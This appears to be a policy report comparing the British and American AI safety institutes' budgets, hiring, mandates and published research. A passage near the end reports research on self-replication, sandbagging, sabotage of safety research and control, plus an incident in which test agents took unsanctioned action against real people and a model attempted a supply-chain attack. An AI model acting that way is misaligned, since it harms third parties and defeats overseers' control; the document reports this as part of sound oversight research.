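A $10 million budget would support about 22 people at $350,000 each. About $0.85 million would go to contracts, $0.68 million to computing and $0.77 million to overhead, leaving $7.7 million for staff. Including those other expenses, the full cost per person is about $454,000 ($350,000 × 1.10 for overhead × 1.18 for contracts and computing).

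| Annual budget | Staff at $454,000 each | Staff at NIST's current average for AI, $683,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 22 | 15 |
| $26 million | 57 | 38 |
| $84 million | 185 | 123 |

All the headcounts in the table are calculated from these costs, not taken from staff records, and they include support staff. The Institute for Progress assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical employees, so about 19 of the 22 people would be doing technical work.

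The last column is a check against NIST's own budget, which has $56 million and 82 full-time equivalents for AI in fiscal 2026, or about $680,000 each. That average includes projects that may spend much more on equipment and outside research than the center does. NIST's request for new money is $16.1 million for 34 positions, or about $472,000 each, which is only 4% above the think tank's figure. NIST expects those positions to provide just 25 full-time equivalents in the first year, presumably because people would join at different times.

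One obvious and acknowledged weakness of the estimate is that it gives everyone the same salary. This overstates pay for administrators and understates it for senior researchers, but the two errors largely cancel out. If three of 22 people are support staff earning $110,000, four are senior researchers earning $225,000 and the rest earn $195,200, the total salary bill is about 3% lower than under the flat rate, a difference of less than one salary at that rate.

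Computing is a bigger uncertainty. At 8%, even the $84 million center would have only $5.7 million a year for computing, which may be too little if the British institute is right that the most informative tests are expensive. If the center spent 30% on computing instead, it could support about 156 people rather than 185.

The stated percentages don't quite reproduce the headline figure of "up to" $84 million. The four areas of work in the model cost $52 million. Adding one support worker for every six technical staff, then overhead, contracts and computing, brings the total to about $79 million. Leadership or event costs may account for the other $5 million. Given the words "up to", the $84 million is better read as an upper estimate than as a precise requirement.

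### The comparison with Britain

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, which matches the 2025 settlement's average of £60 million a year at $1.33 to the pound. The ratio depends heavily on which figures are used.

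| American figure | British figure | American budget as a share of the British |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million appropriation | £60 million, the 2025 settlement | About 1/8 |
| $15 million, including the loan | £60 million | About 1/5 |
| $10 million appropriation | £100 million, if the October 2026 increase covers three years | About 1/13 |
| $27 million request | £100 million | About 1/5 |

Even if Congress grants the whole request, the relative gap would be about the same as when the center had its loan, because British funding is rising too.

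The comparison understates the American effort. NIST has at least $45 million a year for AI research and measurement outside the center, and some of that work supports the same standards and tests. Other departments also test AI, and the Institute for Progress expects the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security to help develop evaluations for chemical, biological and nuclear risks because they already have the specialists. These departments' spending is not in the center's budget, and the intelligence agencies' spending is mostly secret.

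Adding NIST's $55 million for AI to the American total would overstate American spending relative to British spending. Much of that money pays for general research unrelated to testing advanced models, and the British total of £60 million leaves out AI work elsewhere in the British government. The British total includes the institute's grants to outside researchers, but not its access to national supercomputers.

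The Institute for Progress calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on its center as Britain does on its institute, the center would get $850 million a year. This figure is hard to reproduce. It is roughly ten times the British institute's budget, but federal spending, at about $7 trillion a year, is only about four times British public spending of about £1.35 trillion ($1.8 trillion). On those figures, matching Britain's share would take $310 million to $340 million a year. The higher number may come from counting all federal spending but only British departmental budgets, which leave out most pensions, benefits and debt interest.

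Neither figure is a good guide to what the center needs, because testing a model takes about the same staff and computing in a large country as in a small one, and a country four times richer does not have four times as many advanced models to test. The Institute for Progress asks for $84 million, rather than a proportionally larger budget, which is close to what Britain already spent before the October increase.

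The United States still has reasons to spend more than Britain. Most of the leading developers are American, and the center's duties include assessing Chinese models and comparing progress between countries. The two institutes could save money by dividing some of the testing between them, as long as each trusted the other's results and developers allowed the institutes to share them.

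## Hiring records and recruitment from the alignment community

When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher. Three years later the institute reported more than 100 technical staff. Records of its growth have gaps, and the American records are much less complete.

### Counting the staff

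The one researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join the department that April. The Taskforce at first measured its growth in years of experience rather than headcount. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported more than 50 years of experience at the frontier of AI in its first progress report in September 2023, up from Rajkumar's three. At the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at 150 years and announced that it had tripled the capacity of its research team. The tripling probably refers to the increase from 50 to 150 years of experience.

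In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the team had 23 technical researchers with a combined 168 years of experience, or about 7.3 years each. If the average was the same in 2023, the Taskforce had about seven researchers in September and 20 or 21 by the end of October. This estimate is rough, because one senior professor can add as many years as several recent graduates. But it suggests that most of the first researchers arrived in the weeks before the Bletchley summit and that the team then barely grew for three months. Hogarth described the months after the summit as a time to consolidate.

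Hogarth aimed to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave the number in May as "over 30" and no longer included the team's combined years of experience. The team had grown by about two people a month since February and needed to add nearly three a month to reach 50 by the end of the year. It is unclear whether it did.

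Accounts from 2026 differ on the institute's size. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, excluding its policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives "roughly 100 employees" in total. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces that the foundation has hired one of the institute's strategists, describes two years of growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff".

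The newspaper may have used the technical staff figure for the whole organisation. The foundation's "hundreds" is harder to explain. By the staffing ratio in the Institute for Progress's cost model, 100 technical staff would need 10 to 17 support workers. The total could reach 200 only if the policy and strategy teams were large or the institute had many more technical staff than it advertised.

| Date | UK figure | What it counts |
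|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers in DSIT |
| September 2023 | About 7 | Researchers, estimated from years of experience |
| October 2023 | About 20 | Researchers, estimated from years of experience |
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers |
| End of 2024 | 50–60 | Target for technical researchers, outcome unclear |
| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | All employees, according to the press |
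| Mid-2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff only |

"Technical staff" may also be a wider category than "technical researchers", since it could include software engineers who don't do research. Some of the growth between 2024 and 2026 may come from that change of label.

There is no comparable series for the United States. The US institute had named seven leaders by April 2024, but the size of the team under them can't be inferred from that. Fortune (2025) reported in February that most of the staff were still on probation, the trial period at the start of a federal job, which usually lasts one or two years. This is consistent with recruiting mainly from outside government, since the institute was only 15 months old and staff who had moved from permanent jobs elsewhere in NIST would normally have finished probation already.

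In November 2026, ABC News called the center "tiny" and mentioned departures without giving a number. The figure of about 22 people is an estimate of how many staff the center could afford on a $10 million budget, not a count of how many worked there.

### How Britain hired quickly

Hogarth came from outside the civil service and reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run the prime minister's domestic private office, and Hogarth praised his talent for recruiting teams. The Taskforce was still part of DSIT and subject to the usual Treasury controls and conflict-of-interest policy. But its leaders had direct access to Downing Street, so they could presumably get decisions about jobs and pay faster than an ordinary team could.

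The Taskforce also used people who could keep their existing jobs. Yarin Gal, its first research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who works on deep learning and alignment, helped plan the research programme before the summit. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang were seconded from the Collective Intelligence Project, which they co-founded. The institute's careers page still mentioned secondments and consulting contracts in November 2026.

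Outside groups supplied more expertise. The Taskforce had 11 partner organisations by the end of October 2023, and the institute had more than 20 by February 2024. Four of the first 11 clearly belonged to the alignment community:

- ARC Evals, which had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help
- Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control
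- the Center for AI Safety, which funds and carries out research on large-scale risks
- Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models

Other partners included Trail of Bits, which is a cybersecurity firm, and Gryphon Scientific, which specialised in biological risks. These partnerships meant the Taskforce could start work on a subject before it had hired its own specialists. The progress reports do not give the value of any contracts, so the cost of this outside help is unknown.

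The rules for technical jobs are also looser than in most of the civil service. According to its careers page, the AI Security Institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, while applicants for other jobs must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. Technical candidates send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews.

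Security vetting is slower, though the institute does not require it for every job. Standard clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually ten. A researcher who moves from California can therefore start work on some projects immediately but may wait years to see the most sensitive material. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people there.

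### Pay

Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join the government the hardest part of building the Frontier AI Taskforce's team. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the taskforce's October 2023 report. Pay for machine learning researchers had risen sharply, and the best-known companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn from colleagues.

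By May 2026, institute staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. The New York Times reported that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Someone who gave up $2 million a year for that maximum salary would take a pay cut of about 90%. A university researcher or junior engineer without such an offer would lose much less, and might earn more.

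The institute pays technical staff above the usual civil service level by adding a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary. Staff receive the allowance with their salary and can spend it as they like, but the institute's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary only. On a £145,000 package with a base salary of £70,000, it would contribute about £20,000, compared with about £42,000 if the whole package were base salary.

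The ordinary US federal pay scale, the General Schedule, ends at almost exactly the same level, $195,200 in Washington. The Institute for Progress thinks the center needs to pay its scientists and engineers at least at the highest grade of that scale, and its senior researchers and team leaders more.

NIST can pay some staff above the ordinary ceiling by creating "scientific or professional" and "senior-level" posts, which are outside the General Schedule, though federal law capped their pay at about $225,000 in 2025. It can also use the excepted service, a category of federal jobs that agencies fill without the standard competitive process. These options do more to help NIST hire quickly and keep a few senior people than to match company pay, since that cap is only about 15% above the ordinary ceiling.

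The center can borrow staff from other agencies and, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, from universities and nonprofits. The Institute for Progress also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation. Companies and philanthropies could then pay for fellowships that bring specialists into NIST. The fellowships would widen the pool of recruits, but some of the money could come from the companies whose models the center tests.

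### The founding recruits in Britain

Geoffrey Irving was the institute's best-known recruit from alignment research. He had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI, which worked on language model alignment, and then the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. He is best known for "debate", a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than the people checking them. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges between them, in the hope that spotting a bad argument is easier than finding the answer.

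Irving became a research director in February 2024 and later chief scientist. Hogarth recalled a potential recruit telling him in July 2023 that the Taskforce might attract some good people but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving told other technical researchers that he had joined because he thought coordination was important and too few people worked on it. In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote when he left for an advisory role, he recommended the institute to others for its access to senior officials and for how directly its research could affect policy.

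Jade Leung joined in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she had worked on governance, including regulation of the most advanced models and safety procedures for future ones. Her doctoral thesis was also on AI governance. She had become chief technology officer by May 2024 and later also advised the prime minister. When she stepped back from both jobs in September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credited her with helping to build the institute's technical research capability.

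Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, arrived with Irving to lead research on how AI affects people and society. He had started working with DeepMind when it was a small start-up.

Rumman Chowdhury came from a different part of the field, having led Twitter's machine learning ethics team and then co-founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public testing of AI models. In October 2023 the Taskforce announced her appointment to work on social harms and safety infrastructure. By February 2024 she and the institute had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", partly so she could concentrate on her own projects. Krueger returned to academia and advocacy around the same time.

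### Where the senior people came from

At least 11 people have led the institute or its research since 2023, according to official announcements and biographies. The table groups them by their main job before they joined.

| Background | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 2 | Irving, Leung |
| Universities | 3 | Gal, Krueger, Summerfield |
| Security services | 1 | Adam Beaumont |
| Other government and politics | 3 | Ilott, Nate Burnikell, Henry de Zoete |
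| Investment and nonprofits | 2 | Hogarth, Chowdhury |

These groups are based on employer, so people from alignment research can fall into any of them. Irving and Krueger clearly came from that field, which makes two of the 11, or three if Leung is counted. Among the six who led research or technology (Gal, Krueger, Chowdhury, Leung, Irving and Summerfield), two were alignment researchers, or three with Leung.

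People from government ran the organisation, although people from the alignment community helped to choose and run its research. None of the three directors came from alignment research. According to the government biographies *Ollie Ilott* and *Adam Beaumont*, Ilott was a career civil servant and Beaumont was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. De Zoete, who became director in August 2026, had advised ministers and helped to set up the institute. He had also founded a technology company, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The government biography *Nate Burnikell* says that Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, had worked on the government's pandemic and Ukraine programmes before he became the Taskforce's head of safety.

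Security officials were also involved long before the institute changed its name. The Taskforce's first advisory board had seven members, three of whom worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ. Paul Christiano was the only member whose career had been mainly in alignment. Another member, Yoshua Bengio, was a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent voice on AI risk.

The evidence is much vaguer below the senior level. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that its researchers had experience from Microsoft, DeepMind and three alignment organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, and the Center for AI Safety. The team had only about seven researchers at the time, so people from the alignment organisations could have made up a large share of it.

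In 2026 the institute said its technical staff came from "industry, academic and nonprofit labs", and The New York Times also listed the intelligence agencies. The alignment community's share has probably fallen as the team has grown, because the institute has needed more cyber specialists and engineers, but neither source gave proportions that would confirm this.

In the United States, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, completed the institute's leadership team in April 2024. Christiano was the only one of the seven leaders with a career in alignment research. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, came from NIST, and Rob Reich, a senior adviser, was a political scientist at Stanford.

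### The dispute over Paul Christiano

Before he became the US institute's head of AI safety, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI. In this method, which became a standard part of building chatbots, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Christiano then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing arm, ARC Evals, later became the independent nonprofit METR.

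In March 2024, about a month before the appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others through evidence and reasoning. Longtermism, which grew out of it, gives great weight to the interests of future generations, and many of its supporters consider preventing an AI catastrophe an urgent priority. Critics argue that this focus draws attention away from already measurable harms, such as bias and misinformation.

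VentureBeat's report relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". VentureBeat did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, and it named no employee who objected. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not responded when the article appeared. One source claimed that Christiano had been "rushed through the hiring process", and VentureBeat wrote that the choice reportedly came directly from Raimondo.

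The two people's accounts are enough to show that somebody close to the process was unhappy, but not that there was a revolt, since they could have been describing the views of a whole laboratory or mostly their own. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which quotes later coverage by Ars Technica, called the report controversial and described the threats only as alleged.

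A related concern rested on firmer evidence than anonymous sources. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had written to NIST to criticise its lack of transparency about planned research grants and its failure to announce a competition for them. Their complaint was about procedure, but VentureBeat linked the letter to a possible grant for RAND, a think tank with ties to effective altruism.

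Raimondo defended the appointments in April by saying that the institute needed the country's top talent and that the people she had chosen were "the best in their fields". Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists had already defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that President Biden's executive order on AI required of NIST. He also thought a quick appointment deserved praise because the order's deadlines were tight.

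Kaushik's argument about qualifications is only partly convincing. Christiano is a computer scientist, not a biologist or a weapons specialist, but he knew how to find out what a model can do, which is half of the job. Testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen also requires someone who can tell whether its instructions would work, and other agencies employ such people.

But Kaushik also sympathized with the objectors. He said NIST's scientists were used to methodical measurement and were now in "uncharted territory", being asked to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it caused some of the agency's best scientists to quit. The objection about measurement is better than the one about effective altruism, because it concerns whether NIST could measure such risks to its usual standard, whoever was in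 charge.

### A small pool of candidates

Besides the worry about Christiano's beliefs, recruiting from a narrow circle can mean that the same few people help shape several organisations. Agreement between those organisations is then weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share assumptions about which dangers to test for. In September 2023, for example, Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board while ARC Evals, which he had started, was one of its first partners. By the following April he had a senior job at the US institute, and the two governments had just agreed to work together on testing.

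Financial conflicts are easier to deal with. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the Taskforce. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. When he discussed the sale with The New York Times in 2026, the company could soon be worth $900 billion. He called the decision "expensive". Taskforce staff were also subject to the government's business appointment rules, which can restrict the jobs officials take after leaving.

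Rules cannot remove the influence of staff members' future careers. Some staff describe their time at the institute as a "tour of duty", and a researcher who hopes to return to an AI company might hesitate to embarrass it. It is somewhat reassuring that, according to The New York Times, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Finding such gaps may also help a tester's career, since the companies need people who can do it.

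The main argument for hiring from the alignment community was that the government had few alternatives. In May 2023, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that nobody in government could get AI oversight right. DSIT had only one researcher, which gave his claim some support. Most people with experience of the largest models worked for the companies that built them. Some of the few outsiders who had tested unreleased models for dangerous abilities worked at alignment nonprofits such as ARC Evals.

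The pay narrowed the pool of recruits further, because someone who accepts a large pay cut to work on AI risk probably already believes that the risk is serious. The institute competed for staff "on mission", so it was likely to attract people from the alignment community even if it never set out to favour them. A government that wanted more sceptics on the team would probably have to pay them more.

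The scarcity argument also applies better to some jobs than others. Britain could find cyber specialists at GCHQ and private security firms, and experts on biological weapons in laboratories and consultancies. It had much less choice of people to study whether a model might deceive its testers, because in 2023 few researchers outside the alignment community and the AI companies had worked on that problem.

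## Mandates and published work before and after the 2025 renamings

In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from their AI institutes' names, though many of the researchers who had taken a pay cut to join wanted to work on AI safety. Britain ruled out work on bias and added work on crime, but its institute published more about losing control of AI systems than it had before. The American center kept the job of testing models under voluntary agreements. Its official duties shifted towards national security and foreign competition, and it went from publishing assessments of American models to publishing assessments of Chinese ones.

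### The British texts

In its founding document of November 2023, the UK government gave the institute three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. Early tests would cover abilities that could help attackers, such as skill in hacking, chemistry or biology, and effects on society, including biased outputs, manipulation and damage to democracy. The institute would also check how well safeguards worked and whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or otherwise escape human control. The government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, listed risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

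Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the name to weapons, cyber attacks and crime. According to the release, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

The institute's work had included bias but not freedom of speech, which its founding document never mentions. The phrase may have been meant for the new US administration. Days earlier, at the AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had called for less regulation of AI, and some in the administration regarded work on misinformation as censorship.

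Fortune reported that the institute had also stopped working on AI-fuelled disinformation. The press release doesn't mention disinformation, and seven months later the institute published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters.

In a published example of its bias research, the AI Safety Institute (2024) invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to give them career advice, as a friend might. The model recommended that a teenager who liked French and history become a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent, but 13% of the time when they were less affluent. In the less affluent case, it usually suggested becoming a historian. The institute also repeated an academic study of image generators and found that newer ones still produced stereotypes.

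Bias was already becoming less of a priority a year before Kyle ruled it out. The institute was then planning to concentrate its societal research on how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs.

The institute's main addition in 2025 was a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office. The team's early work would include countering AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre. Security officials had played a role since the Taskforce, and these ties extended it.

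Kyle claimed that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the same announcement dropped bias from the institute's work, which doesn't fit Kyle's claim. That claim turned out to be about right for most other subjects, although this was hard to tell from the announcement because it didn't mention loss of control.

The subject reappeared within a month, when the institute published its approach to preventing misuse and loss of control. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

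| Subject | Founding document, November 2023 | Renaming, February 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included |
| Other crime, such as fraud | Not listed | New team | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
| Wider effects on society | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
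| Bias | Included | Ruled out | Not among the six areas |

A day after the agenda, the institute's alignment researchers published their own, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*. They started from the view that no known technical safeguard is reliable for AI more capable than people. For each promising line of alignment research, they planned to sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and turn the gaps in it into problems for specialists in established academic fields. The programme is recognisably the alignment community's, and the institute published it less than three months after "safety" was removed from its name.

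The institute could fit all this under its new name because ministers had changed the meaning of "security". The 2023 document put both AI security and AI safety within the institute's scope. It defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, while AI safety covered every kind of harm, deliberate or accidental. Under those definitions, an AI security institute would mostly protect models from hackers. In 2025 "security" referred to national security and crime. The research agenda extended it to any risk that could cause severe and widespread harm, but a later minister could narrow it again without another renaming.

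### The American texts

The American institute had set out its aims in a May 2024 strategy. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the strategy rested on the principles that useful AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute would advance that science, spread good practice and support other organisations in the field. Raimondo also wanted the rules for AI to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust".

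On 3 June 2025, Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, replaced this mandate with a list of six duties. The word "safety" appears in the Commerce Department statement only as part of the institute's old name.

| Function | May 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Advanced models, for "potential and emerging risks" | Risks to national security, especially "demonstrable risks" |
| Guidance | Evaluations and ways to reduce risk | Security of AI systems, and voluntary industry standards |
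| Foreign models | Not mentioned | Their abilities, adoption, security flaws and possible hidden behaviour |
| Work abroad | A network of AI safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation and seeking American dominance of standards |

The change from "potential and emerging" to "demonstrable" risks could matter most to alignment researchers. A hacking test can demonstrate a cyber risk directly, but it is harder to demonstrate that a more capable model might one day escape its developers' control, and most of the evidence in 2025 came from simulations. Officials could cite the new wording to exclude alignment research, but they could also continue it, because the statement gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons only as examples.

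The duties also differ for foreign and American models. The center is to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. A backdoor is a hidden weakness or instruction that someone can trigger later. Alignment researchers look for covert behavior in every advanced model, since training can produce it unintentionally, but the center's stated duties do not include looking for it in American ones.

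Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* pointed out that resisting foreign regulation was a new duty. This duty is in tension with testing, because if the center found a serious flaw in an American model, a foreign regulator might cite it to justify the kind of rule the center is supposed to oppose.

Lutnick presented the change as a sharp break, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to limit them, and its guidance and agreements with companies remained voluntary. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as "more or less the same", which is fair for testing and standards, but the international work had changed substantially.

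Before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the administration planned to keep "safety" in the name. One of its two sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. If the draft was genuine, at least some officials thought "safety" was compatible with the administration's aims. Nobody has publicly explained why the planned name was dropped.

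NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the current duties. Apart from the switch to "SI", the main change is that the list now refers to NIST staff in two places where it used to refer to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

### The consortium and its agreements

NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations that help it develop measurements and guidelines for AI. The consortium had more than 280 members, who joined under research agreements with the agency. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and redirected the consortium towards measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

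The consortium kept some older subjects. NIST restarted its group on chemical and biological security. Another of the six groups studies bias, misinformation and leaks of sensitive information in partnership with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis. The American consortium therefore treats bias as a security problem, whereas British ministers had ruled it out as a distraction from security.

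Outsiders cannot tell whether the change in consortium members' terms also changed their work. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

### What the British institute published

The AI Security Institute posted 97 items on its blog between February 2024 and October 2026, 25 before the renaming and 72 after. The table sorts them by main subject.

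| Main subject | Before (12 months) | After (20 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and loss of control | 2 | 18 |
| Cyber | 1 | 9 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 8 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 | 6 |
| Other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 1 | 2 |
| General tests, methods and tools | 11 | 17 |
| Partnerships and news about the institute | 7 | 9 |

Posts on alignment and loss of control grew from 8% of the total to 25%, and those on cyber from 4% to about 13%. Posts on effects on people and society rose only slightly, from 8% to 11%. The early figures are so small that one or two posts would change them noticeably, and several posts could fit under more than one heading. The institute also tended to cover many dangers in a single post at first. A May 2024 update, for example, reported tests of cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities together. Part of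 the increase in specialised posts therefore came from a larger organisation publishing its results separately.

In the rest of 2025, after the renaming, the institute published seven posts on alignment and loss of control and none mainly about cyber. All nine cyber posts came in 2026, at least a year after "security" was added to the institute's name. Two were evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The growing abilities of such models explain the turn to cyber better than the new name does.

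Much of the work on loss of control concerned whether a model would act against the people using it, a question the security agencies had not previously needed to ask. RepliBench, a set of tests, divided self-copying into smaller skills and included tasks for each, often using imitation websites and networks. Other researchers studied "control", meaning ways to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. Researchers also tried to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and checked whether models would sabotage safety research.

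The distinction between cyber risk and loss of control then failed to hold during one of the institute's own tests. In the second half of 2026, the institute disclosed in an incident report that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker compromises software that other people rely on. After that, officials would find it difficult to deny that such behaviour was a demonstrable risk.

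For one test described in the research agenda, the criminal misuse team wrote requests for help with various crimes, reworded them many times and put them to several models. Another language model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that the test measured whether a model would agree to help, not whether its help would work, and that it covered only single written requests.

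The institute continued its societal research but no longer studied bias. Besides the study of voters, it published a large experiment on AI persuasion in the journal Science and studied chatbot flattery, whether chatbots admit to being AI when asked, and how much AI raises productivity at work. By February 2026, the Alignment Project had chosen its first 60 projects, and new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million.

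### The Trends Report and the letter to the prime minister

On 18 December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its first public overview of its test results. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence among its subjects. These are close to the subjects in the 2023 founding document, except that bias is absent. The institute concentrated on leading language models released between 2022 and October 2025, so the report combined tests from before and after the renaming in a single series.

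A much shorter document, a four-page letter about AI companies using AI to build their next models, got more political attention. The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent it to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. Burnham read two passages to a committee of MPs the next day and published the letter that afternoon. Byrne (2026), the MP who had questioned him, published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

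The directors reported evidence that this use of AI was speeding up development. They wrote that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement (recursive self-improvement). They also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that they knew of no reliable evidence that the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

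This last passage comes from The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report. The report also attributes a stronger statement to the letter, that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says those words himself after he finishes quoting the directors, who were more cautious than he was.

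The letter gives the directors' judgment of where AI is heading, which is weaker evidence than a test result. It also suited Burnham, who used it to launch his plans for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and the institute is to publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami.

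But the letter is strong evidence about the institute's mandate. The 2023 founding document suggested tracking whether people could use AI to create more powerful AI, and described the institute's tests as an early warning system. Three years later, after the renaming, the institute's directors warned the prime minister about that same subject, and he made the warning public under the heading of safety.

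### American assessments of Chinese models

In November and December 2024, the American institute and its British counterpart published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, the American center published two assessments of Chinese models, one of them again with the British institute.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model available at the time. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months before it. On cyber tasks it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months before it.

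CAISI compared models across many tests by putting them on a single scale, where gaining 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91% of them if it gained 400 points.

NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested, but this offers limited protection because people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

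The British institute similarly found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The two institutes also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. Their agreement makes the results more credible, though less so than if they had worked entirely separately.

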